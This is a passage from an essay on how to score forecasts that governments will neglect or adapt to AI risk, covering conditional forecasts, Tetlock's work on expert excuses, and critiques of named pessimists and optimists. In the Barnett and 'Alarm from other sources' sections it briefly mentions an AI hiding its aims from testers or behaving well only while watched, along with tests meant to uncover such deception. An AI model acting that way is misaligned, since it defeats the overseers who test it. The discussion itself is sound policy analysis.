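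Scoring a conditional forecast works only if the condition covers every route by which the forecast could affect the outcome. For a warning of danger, the obvious condition is what governments do. A forecast of neglect can't use government action as its condition, because that is what it predicts. It needs an earlier condition, such as how many people lobby full time or how much donors spend. One usable forecast is "Governments will neglect AI if fewer than 20 people are lobbying them about it." If the condition were instead that governments don't take AI seriously, the forecast would be true by definition.

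Conditional forecasts are also easy to exaggerate. Ordinary scoring rules count only the forecast whose condition was met, so someone who is certain to warn people could raise their forecast for what happens without a warning from 90% to 99% and lose no points. Boeken and colleagues proved that the usual rules can't be relied on to get correct forecasts from people here, even when the conditions are well chosen. Judges therefore need outside evidence about what would have happened without the warnings, such as the behaviour of governments that the warnings hardly reached.

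### Four ways to score the pessimists

None of the main forecasts of neglect came with a probability, so a Brier score would require inventing one. Even with a probability, a single outcome would be weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since someone who is right to say 90% still misses one time in ten. A judge can still apply four rules, but the verdict depends on the rule and on the cutoff date for judging the outcome.

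| Rule | End of 2023 | Early 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As literally stated | Wrong if "neglect" meant no response, undecided if it meant a weak one | Close to right about Washington, wrong about Britain | Wrong about no response, still undecided about a weak one |
| As a conditional forecast: neglect unless somebody presses | Fairly good for catastrophic risk | Fairly good | Doubtful |
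| Adjusted for the forecaster's influence | Hardly better than the literal verdict | The same | The same |
| By whether the stated mechanism held | Poor | Good in Washington | Mixed |

Under the literal rule, anyone who implied that governments would ignore the danger scores badly, because in 2023 they plainly didn't. But a judge assessing Washington in February 2025, just after Trump revoked Biden's order, would have scored them much higher. By December 2026, Trump's own order on testing and the safety accord would have changed the verdict again. If a forecast has no date, the judge can change its score by choosing when to check it.

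Hobbhahn predicted that there would be no foundational law on AI before 2030. The European Union agreed on its AI Act a year after he wrote, so his forecast looks wrong unless he meant only the United States. It is too early, though, to say how effective the Act will be. Soares predicted that a warning shot wouldn't make governments act sanely, and this had no real test until Anthropic restricted Mythos in April 2026. The US government reacted within about two months, which is more than his essay suggested. But the reaction was national and mostly voluntary, well short of the coordination he had said would not happen.

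The same claims do better at first if they are read as conditional forecasts, which say that governments would neglect AI risk unless somebody pressed them. Advocates did press the American and British governments, so a response there doesn't contradict the forecast. In China and Brussels, where the advocates had little influence, early rules on AI largely left out catastrophe, as the forecast would suggest. The Trump administration fits less well, because it had rejected the advocates and still acted after Mythos, though only once Anthropic had publicised the danger.

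The conditional reading is also generous to the forecasters. Neither Yudkowsky's law of continued failure nor Soares's claim about warning shots contains an "unless", so a judge who adds one is scoring a forecast they didn't make.

Adjusting for influence means asking how surprising the government response would be if the forecaster had been right about what would happen without the forecast. Suppose the chance of neglect without the forecast was 90%. If the forecast cut that by 54 points, as in the worked example, a response had a 64% chance and doesn't discredit the forecaster. If the forecast cut it by only two points, a response had a 12% chance, and the forecaster was probably wrong from the start. The evidence from 2023 looks much more like the second case, because officials reacted to new models and to warnings of danger, and hardly anyone mentioned forecasts of neglect. Pessimism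 may even have discouraged some lobbying. If it added two points to the chance of neglect, a response had only an 8% chance, and adjusting for influence makes the forecaster's score slightly worse.

A defender of the pessimists could point out that many of them also warned of the danger, and that their warnings had some influence, but this is a poor excuse for an unqualified forecast. Someone who plans to spend years warning people can't be expected to foresee ChatGPT, but he should account for the likely effect of his own warnings when he predicts what governments will do.

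Judging a forecast by mechanism means asking whether events happened for the reasons the forecaster gave. Yudkowsky expected people to hold back until a clear sign made concern respectable, but in 2023 governments acted while experts were still arguing. By early 2025, some of the pessimists' reasoning looked much more accurate. Hobbhahn had expected AI safety to become part of the culture wars, and Trump's party promised to repeal Biden's order. Byrnes had expected politicians to protect research that creates jobs, and Vance put opportunity ahead of safety. The response to Mythos then weakened the pessimists' case again. Hobbhahn had imagined people forgetting a lethal AI disaster within a week, but Mythos had killed nobody, and officials were still setting deadlines eight months after Anthropic restricted it.

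This rule identifies forecasters who were right by luck, and it gives some credit to those who understood the obstacles but misjudged their strength. It can also reward forecasters who list so many obstacles that one is bound to occur. The literal rule should come first because it leaves the least room for reinterpretation. The other three should change the verdict only when something the forecaster wrote at the time supports the change.

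### "My warning worked"

The main objection to allowing for a forecast's influence on the outcome is that it can excuse every failed forecast of disaster, since the forecaster can always claim that the warning prevented it. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has spent decades studying excuses of this kind. His best-known project, reported in 2005, collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) reports that the project found overconfidence, hindsight bias and self-serving reasoning about what might have been.

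In *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics*, Tetlock also describes going back to experts after events had proved them right or wrong. Some had predicted in 1988 that the Soviet Communist Party would become more authoritarian over the next five years. When it lost power, they tended to point out that the hardliners' coup of 1991 had nearly succeeded. Others had expected white minority rule in South Africa to continue or become harsher, and they tended to say that it would have without F. W. de Klerk and Nelson Mandela. Tetlock called this the "I was almost right" defence. Experts also told him that they had only got the timing wrong, or that they had made the right mistake because underestimating a threat would have been worse.

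AI pessimists can use all of these defences. They can say that the collapse of Biden's order shows they were almost right, that the real neglect is still to come, and that it was safer to expect too little of governments than too much. Any of these replies might be correct, and Tetlock was careful not to treat every defence as bias. But he found that the more confident experts had been, the more defences they used. Experts who strongly defended a failed prediction also tended not to lose confidence afterwards, while those who didn't defend it tended to become less confident.

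The closest parallel to the claim "my warning worked" comes from the end of the Cold War. In Effective Altruism's *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock recalled that American conservatives had thought the West could contain the Soviet Union but that it would never change. Liberals had feared that Ronald Reagan was driving it back towards Stalinism. Neither side expected Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms, but nearly everyone felt vindicated by them, and the conservatives' new account was "We drove [the Soviets] to transform."

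This account contradicts the original forecast. If outside pressure could transform the Soviet Union, then the system was capable of change all along. Similarly, a fatalist about AI policy can't say that governments ignore warnings and then take credit because they listened to his. Someone who always said that governments would respond to pressure doesn't need the excuse that his warning changed the outcome, because his conditional forecast didn't fail. The excuse is useful only to someone who predicted neglect unconditionally but believed, and preferably wrote down, that the prediction might help prevent it.

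One of Tetlock's experiments suggests a way to test such beliefs. He and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow asked experts to go through the Cuban missile crisis day by day and estimate the chance that it would end violently. Experts who considered specific ways events could have gone differently thought that violence had remained possible for longer. A pessimist who believes his warnings led governments to act could likewise list the ways they might have acted without them, starting with ChatGPT and Biden's worries about faked voices. But people find detailed stories more plausible than they should, so the exercise can leave them believing in too many alternatives at once.

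### What a forecaster must write beforehand

A forecaster who wants credit for defeating his own prophecy has to make the claim before the outcome is known. His forecast should include:

1. a definition of neglect that a stranger could apply, and a date;
2. one probability for a world with the warning and another for a world without it;
3. the route by which he expects the warning to work, naming who would hear it and what they would do;
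4. an observation that would show the warning had made no difference, such as the same response in countries it never reached.

Suppose a forecaster had written in 2020 that there was an 85% chance that no G7 government would order AI developers to report dangerous capabilities by the end of 2023, but only a 60% chance if there was a well-funded campaign and a public letter from leading scientists. Biden's order would have met that description. Because the campaign took place, the judge should score the 60% forecast, which gives a Brier score of 0.36 instead of about 0.72 for the 85%. The forecaster is still penalized for being too gloomy, but half as much. He couldn't safely have protected himself by writing 5% for the campaign case, because he would have scored terribly if the campaign had failed.

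The 85% is still unscored, and the third and fourth items can help score it. If officials ignored the risk in countries without a campaign but cited the letter in countries with one, the judge has some reason to believe the 85%. If both groups acted at the same time after the same product launch, the forecaster can no longer use the warning's effect as an excuse.

Another method is to keep the forecast private. Venn's Jonah could have told a friend what would really happen, and a modern forecaster could publish a danger warning and leave a sealed forecast of the government's response with someone trustworthy. Nobody reads the sealed forecast until later, so it can't affect the response and the judge can score it in the ordinary way, though it should still allow for the effect of the public warning. Forecasters can also predict only a short period ahead, as some Covid-19 researchers did because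 new public health measures would have little time to change the figures. Similarly, publishing a forecast that no legislature will pass an AI law in the next three months is unlikely to make it false, though such a forecast is also less interesting.

No forecast of neglect from before 2023 meets these conditions. Hobbhahn's comes closest, with a date and a detailed mechanism, but he didn't separately estimate what would happen if people took his scenario as a warning. The pessimists therefore can't excuse their wrong forecasts by saying that their warnings changed the outcome, though this may be true for one or two of them.

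### Good warnings that people remember as false alarms

Strict scoring can also be unfair in the other direction. If an intelligence analyst had known enough about the September 11 attacks to warn of them in time, the police would have arrested some men with knives and airline tickets, and many people would have doubted that there had ever been a serious plot.

Even a warning that nobody heeds can look false when the risk was real but unlikely. An accurate warning about a danger with a 10% chance of happening will look false nine times out of ten. Whether it was worth giving depends on how bad the danger was and how burdensome the precautions were, and a Brier score includes neither.

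Early warnings are hurt most when people judge forecasts too soon. Suppose one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% a year and another puts it at 1%. The chance of three years without a catastrophe is about 86% on the first forecast and 97% on the second. After three such years, a listener who had thought the two equally credible should favour the second by only about 53 to 47, though in ordinary conversation the first person would already seem hysterical.

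In 2023, some people feared that the public would tire of AI warnings before the danger arrived. In early 2025 they seemed to have been right, at least about Washington. Since Mythos, those who expected worry to grow along with AI's abilities have had the stronger case.

If banks and hospitals repair the weaknesses Mythos found and no wave of attacks follows, people could come to remember it as a false alarm. Critics could say that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. They may be right, but the absence of attacks wouldn't prove that, nor would it prove that the restriction prevented them. Better evidence would be how serious the repaired flaws were, whether attackers were already looking for them, and what happened to organisations that left them open. Italy's quiet New Year in 2000 damaged the Y2K warners' case because Italy had made comparatively few repairs.

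## Did optimists rely on the alarm they discounted?

Optimists shouldn't take credit for adaptation that other people's warnings produced if pessimists can't take credit afterwards for defeating their own forecasts. Suppose a man predicts that his town will not flood, partly because engineers inspect the levees every year. His forecast is reasonable, and becomes awkward only if he also calls the engineers scaremongers and wants the town to stop paying them. Even then, he may be right about the flood, because the town may ignore his advice.

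A forecast that society will adapt to AI conflicts with dismissing alarm only if two conditions hold:

1. Alarm is part of how the adaptation happens.
2. The forecaster also says that alarm is unneeded or harmful.

Optimists are not at fault if they expect people to adapt because somebody warns them, and they welcome the warnings. They are also not at fault if they think there is already enough alarm and more would add nothing, just as the man might think his town has enough engineers. But they would then need some idea of how much alarm is enough. Optimism can also do harm by itself because, as Schubert noted, people may do less about a problem if they hear that others will solve it.

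### Barnett's regulation by default

The most specific optimistic forecast came from Barnett, in the November 2023 essay where he argued that new AI models had prompted governments to act. He thought society would most likely adopt broad safety rules as companies released more powerful systems. He expected the rules to get stricter along with "popular, growing fears about losing control of the technology".

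Barnett gave a 60–90% chance that the United States would adopt rules before 2035 with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models, and a 75–94% chance if transformative AI arrived before then. An AI might hide its aims from the people testing it. Testers could run the model in a simulation, question it after altering its weights to make it "drunk", or use a second model as a lie detector. Barnett didn't claim that any of these tests would be foolproof.

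He had three reasons. People think ahead and often rely on well-informed experts. AI improves over years, which gives researchers time to show how it can go wrong. And people naturally don't want to be killed.

Alarm is part of this forecast, both in the growing fears and in the expert advice, since most experts on AI deception worry about it. Barnett expected governments to adopt roughly the rules that mainstream safety researchers from LessWrong would write if they were in charge. Regulators would have trouble writing such rules without hearing from those researchers or people like them.

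The second condition fits him less well. He opposed "blanket public advocacy", but he wanted experts to guide policy and told his critics that he supported people trying to make the rules well targeted. He also thought the values of future AIs might drift over the long term, and he didn't expect that problem to solve itself. So he discounted public campaigns while relying on expert warnings. These positions are consistent if the public's fears come from using AI, but campaigns are another likely source of those fears, and the 2023 polls can't distinguish between the two sources.

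By April 2024 Barnett was more firmly against advocacy. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a collection of his short posts, he wrote that the response to AI would be strong even if effective altruists did nothing. He could think of almost no technology that society clearly regulated too little, so he thought pushing for more rules would probably lead to too many. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggested synthetic biology and gain-of-function research as examples. He added that AI itself needed much stricter security against theft, whether or not its goals were hard to control. Barnett asked why the biological research needed more regulation.

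Even if Barnett was right that societies usually regulate technologies too heavily, his evidence doesn't show that they would do so without campaigners. Nuclear power and genetically modified crops, two common examples of heavy regulation, both had determined and well-organised opponents. Their history supports a forecast that governments will regulate AI if people campaign for it, and that forecast is a poor reason for campaigners to stop.

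### Shah's world without a safety field

Rohin Shah was more careful about which help he was assuming away. He was a doctoral student at Berkeley when he gave an interview in August 2019, published as AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019). He put the chance at very roughly 90% that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by pursuing goals that conflicted with ours, even if longtermists (people who give great weight to the long-term future) did nothing further. He imagined that the AI safety field vanished, but that its past work survived and conscientious AI researchers carried on. His estimate therefore assumes that the early warnings had already been given.

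He relied mostly on AI improving gradually. He expected that systems would fail in small ways before they could fail catastrophically, and that researchers would fix the causes instead of patching the symptoms and releasing the system again. He knew that several people would dispute the second prediction. His evidence was that after someone noticed that AI systems were unfair, researchers produced a great deal of work on fairness.

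The people who noticed the bias had raised an alarm of their own. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica accused a program used in American courts of bias against black defendants. Two years later, researchers showed that commercial face-analysis software made most of its mistakes on darker-skinned women. Shah's example supports the view that adaptation needs alarm, though the alarm didn't have to be about extinction.

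The charge against Shah fails on the second condition because he never said alarm was unneeded. One commenter on Bergal's *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* pointed out that a 10% chance of extinction is a very good reason to work on the problem. Shah has worked on it himself, and now leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

He also warned readers not to take the number too seriously, writing that on another day he might have said 80% or 95%. The estimate covered only AI working against people, so it left out, for example, someone using AI to kill. It also depended heavily on gradual progress. If AI went from below human level to far beyond it within a week, he put the chance of doom at about 70%, perhaps more.

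In a 2026 interview with Wiblin, Shah said that a model such as Google's Gemini has to satisfy perhaps 100 constraints with one set of weights, and that a change meant to improve safety can unexpectedly disrupt several of the others. Developers may therefore be tempted to make the kind of shallow repair that he had earlier predicted they would avoid.

### Engineers and superforecasters

The psychologist Steven Pinker gave alarm about AI much less credit. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he described AI as a technology like any other, which engineers develop in steps, test before use and keep adjusting for safety. He quoted Stuart Russell's remark that civil engineers don't talk about "building bridges that don't fall down" but just call it building bridges. Pinker also thought warnings of doom could do harm, because people can worry about only so much and exaggerated fears have helped start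 wars and arms races.

Pinker clearly discounted the alarm. By his own account he didn't rely on it, because engineers make their products safe as part of the job. But he took that reassurance from Russell, who has spent years warning that AI researchers don't yet build in safety the way bridge builders do.

Pinker's chapter on the environment is also hard to reconcile with his treatment of AI. In that chapter he credits environmental progress to activists, laws and treaties as well as new technology. He adopts the economist Paul Romer's distinction between complacent optimism, like that of a child waiting for presents, and conditional optimism, like that of a child who can have a treehouse if he finds some wood and persuades his friends to help. Pinker is a conditional optimist about the environment, but he leaves out the need to persuade people when he discusses AI, so the charge fits him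 better than it fits Barnett or Shah.

Optimists sometimes cite the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. It included 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% for the participating AI experts. Sceptical participants doubted that very advanced AI was close and thought that killing every human would be extremely difficult. Some also expected people to take precautions as the danger grew.

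The superforecasters were forecasting for the actual world, in which advocates warn about AI risk. A superforecaster should give a low number whether they think the warnings will work or the danger is imaginary, so the 0.38% estimate can't show whether the warnings are needed. The superforecasters were consistent, but an optimist who uses their estimate to tell advocates to stop is like someone who wants to dismiss flood engineers because floods are rare.

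### Are the "normal technology" authors now forecasting neglect?

In April 2025 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expected AI to transform the economy over decades and argued that people could stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. If AI turned out to be normal in this sense, they wrote, drastic measures based on fear of superintelligence would make things much worse. Their forecast was for the median outcome, and they gave no probabilities.

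*AI as Normal Technology* recommended resilience to catastrophic risks, meaning a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Narayanan summed up how prepared people were for such risks in slides of the same title: "We have work to do but we're on track."

By 2026 the two sounded less comfortable. In May they published *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* with the same institute, and wrote that they didn't think the transition would be "smooth by default". They said AI-assisted hacking would put schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies at real risk, and called the government's record on resilience "underwhelming". They agreed with people who feared AI more on measures such as audits and transparency, but had yet to see concrete federal action even on those.

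They blamed this on how the American government works. Making a country resilient requires Congress to pass laws and spend money, agencies to cooperate, and many local bodies to act on what they are told. Decades of accumulated vetoes and procedures have made the government bad at this. Restricting AI companies is easier, because the president can do it alone and the companies bear most of the burden.

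In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) went further and called resilience "the most neglected component today" of society's defences. It also said institutions needed serious reform.

Other recent work supports their complaint. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, found that operators of American critical infrastructure were adopting AI faster than anyone could guard against the risks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that progress on responsible AI in general was uneven and slower than the spread of AI, although more countries had set up safety institutes and more organisations had adopted policies.

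The authors' complaint mostly describes present neglect, like Karnofsky's survey of AI funding in 2016. Their forecast is that if policymakers don't invest heavily in resilience, they will be forced into extraordinary measures that are more burdensome and less effective. They therefore forecast neglect only conditionally, like the safe version of Jonah. They don't think governments are bound to fail, and in the November essay they announced that they were starting a research organisation, STABL, to work on the problem. Like the advocates, they believe governments will neglect something important unless somebody presses them.

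Kapoor and Narayanan's explanation of the neglect is similar to the reasoning in Soares's essay on warning shots. But Soares doubted that governments could manage even a ban on dangerous virus research, whereas Kapoor and Narayanan think governments find restrictions easiest.

Kapoor and Narayanan discount fears of AI catastrophe, but people with those fears helped to produce some of the resilience that the two want. They recommend better screening of orders for synthetic biology. Alstott had urged the Senate to require such screening, and Biden's order adopted part of the idea. Kapoor and Narayanan also call Project Glasswing important, though insufficient. Through it, Anthropic gave Mythos to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software.

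But the two object to certain policies rather than to warnings in general. A review in the legal journal Jotwell noted that they opposed only aggressive safety laws, such as the California bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, and did not object to laws against present harms. They also did not think adapting would be easy, and wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that policymakers would have to react nimbly to effects nobody could foresee.

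Narayanan had also credited underrepresented groups with useful warnings. The day after the extinction statement appeared in May 2023, he, Seth Lazar and Jeremy Howard published a reply, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). They pointed out that these groups had long drawn attention to AI's dangers for society "without receiving so much attention", and wanted others to build on that work. According to MINT Lab's *Response to Statement on Existential Risk*, they thought the danger came from the people who control AI, not directly from AI. So Narayanan does count warnings among the causes of adaptation, but he would rather the public listened to these groups than to those warning of extinction.

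### Alarm from other sources

An optimist can accept that adaptation requires alarm and still deny that it requires warnings about extinction. Kapoor and Narayanan's history of computer security supports this. When malicious programs first spread across the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. These attacks were alarming enough by themselves to make the industry adopt better patching, automated testing and rewards for people who reported flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan admit, though, that the change was painful and that government help could plausibly have reduced the damage.

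Lawsuits, newspaper investigations and lost customers can have the same effect. A hospital that cancels a contract after an AI makes dangerous mistakes gives the developer a strong reason to fix them, whatever its managers think about superintelligence. The early rules in China and the EU also show that governments can worry about AI without much prompting from the advocates.

This works best when harm is quick, visible and small enough to survive. One of Barnett's readers pointed out that tobacco and asbestos companies operated for decades before regulation seriously impeded them, even though there were plenty of doctors, journalists and lawyers. An AI that behaves well only while people are testing it would give even less warning. The optimists' reply is therefore convincing for hacking and fraud but much weaker for the dangers that most worried the advocates.

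Optimists also argue that too much alarm produces bad rules. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any information online about making bombs. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. The government also restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

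Barnett's example was the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which made it illegal to bypass the digital locks on films, music and software, even for people who then copied nothing illegally. Some critics think this discouraged cryptography research and made computers less secure.

These harms were real, but none of the three cases resulted from early warnings about a speculative catastrophe. Feinstein was responding to a bombing, officials feared criminals they already knew about, and Congress wanted to stop copyright violators. If anything, the cases should worry an optimist who would rather rely on incidents to prompt action, because legislators are unlikely to write careful laws just after a disaster. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 was also a reaction to an incident. Early warnings at least give officials time to prepare something better,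 if they use it.

Optimists can answer the charge of inconsistency with the argument about bad rules, because someone can believe that moderate alarm helps and that a lot of alarm does harm. The disagreement is then about how much alarm there already is, and Barnett and Kapoor's group seem to differ on that. In 2024 Barnett expected too much regulation by default, while in 2026 Kapoor and his colleagues thought governments were doing too little about resilience.

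### A bet that nobody can settle

One of Barnett's critics on LessWrong tried to find terms for a bet on their disagreement and offered several rough forecasts, including one about how many Americans would call AI the most important issue in 2028. Barnett wanted to forecast how strict, how good and how broad the rules would be, rather than public opinion. He had already set up a question about his deception forecast on Manifold, a prediction market.

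The critic pointed out that the market covers only the real world, where the advocates are at work. He had bet on yes himself, so two people who disagreed about whether the advocates mattered were on the same side of the bet.

If the United States adopts the rules by 2035, Barnett and his critic can still disagree about whether it would have done so without the advocates. The market would be more informative if the United States did not adopt them. Barnett's forecast would then be wrong, and so, probably, would his claim that the rules would have passed without the advocates, since rules that fail with their help would be unlikely to pass without it. He could still argue that the advocates had provoked a backlash.

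Barnett replied that a precise prediction was still better than the vague ones people usually made. This is a fair defence of his forecast. But his advice to campaigners depends on how the outcome would differ if they stopped, and the market leaves out that comparison.

Shah's 90% estimate has the same problem. The safety field continued after 2019, and he went on to lead part of it. If people survive the arrival of advanced AI, nobody will be able to observe whether they would have survived without the field's work.

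Barnett and his critic could instead bet on whether the government of a country with no AI safety groups will require tests for deception by 2035. That would be closer to what they disagree about, although officials there could copy American or British rules that safety advocates had influenced.

### The optimists' scores

The four rules used for the pessimists also work for optimists, and the cutoff date matters just as much. In November 2023, Barnett's forecast that governments would regulate AI more strictly as it improved would have looked impressive. By February 2025 Trump had revoked Biden's order, and the forecast looked poor as a prediction of US policy. It has looked better since Mythos, but the commitments companies made to the White House in 2026 are voluntary, and there is still no federal rule of the kind Barnett described.

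His deception forecast has a clear date but gives a range instead of a single probability. If the rules arrive in time, his Brier score will be between 0.01 and 0.16, depending on which probability in the range the judge uses. If they don't, it will be between 0.36 and 0.81.

A judge who reads the pessimists' forecasts as "neglect unless somebody presses" could also read the optimists' as "adaptation, provided that somebody raises the alarm". This reading helps most of the optimists, but it is fair only if they wrote something like it. Barnett came close when he mentioned growing fears and expert advice. Shah instead assumed that longtermists would do no further work, and Pinker set no such condition for AI.

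Adjusting for influence changes very little. Optimistic forecasts might have made officials complacent, but there is no good evidence that these ones did.

| Forecast | As literally stated | If read as depending on alarm | By whether the mechanism held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett, 2023: 60–90% for American rules on AI deception before 2035 | Undecided | Undecided, but more plausible | Good on fear and expert advice, poor on steadily stricter rules |
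| Shah, 2019: about 90% that AI won't cause extinction this way, without further longtermist work | Impossible to observe, since the work continued | Undecided | Good on small failures coming first, uncertain on thorough repairs |
| Pinker, 2018: engineers will make AI safe as they do other technologies | Too vague to score | More plausible | Mixed |
| Superforecasters, 2022: 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 | Undecided | No change, since the forecast already allows for alarm | Poor on the speed of AI progress |
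| Narayanan, slides: preparation for catastrophic risks is "on track" | Doubtful | Less doubtful | Mixed |
| Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026: governments must invest in resilience or be forced into extraordinary measures | Good so far | No change | Good so far |

The superforecasters gave only a 2.3% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. This error weakens one of the reasons for their extinction forecast, because if AI improves faster than they expected, people have less time to notice problems and take precautions. The extinction forecast could still be right, since it also rested on how hard it would be to kill everyone.

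Pinker gets a mixed mark because Anthropic tested Mythos and held it back, much as he would expect of good engineers. But worry about AI safety helped to create Anthropic, so its caution is weak evidence that engineers would have been as careful without the alarm.

Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 forecast has been the most accurate so far. Within weeks of their essay, the Commerce Department cut off all foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, which is close to the extraordinary measures they had described. The cutoff came too soon to show that investing in resilience would have prevented it, because no government could have secured its hospitals and power grids in a month.
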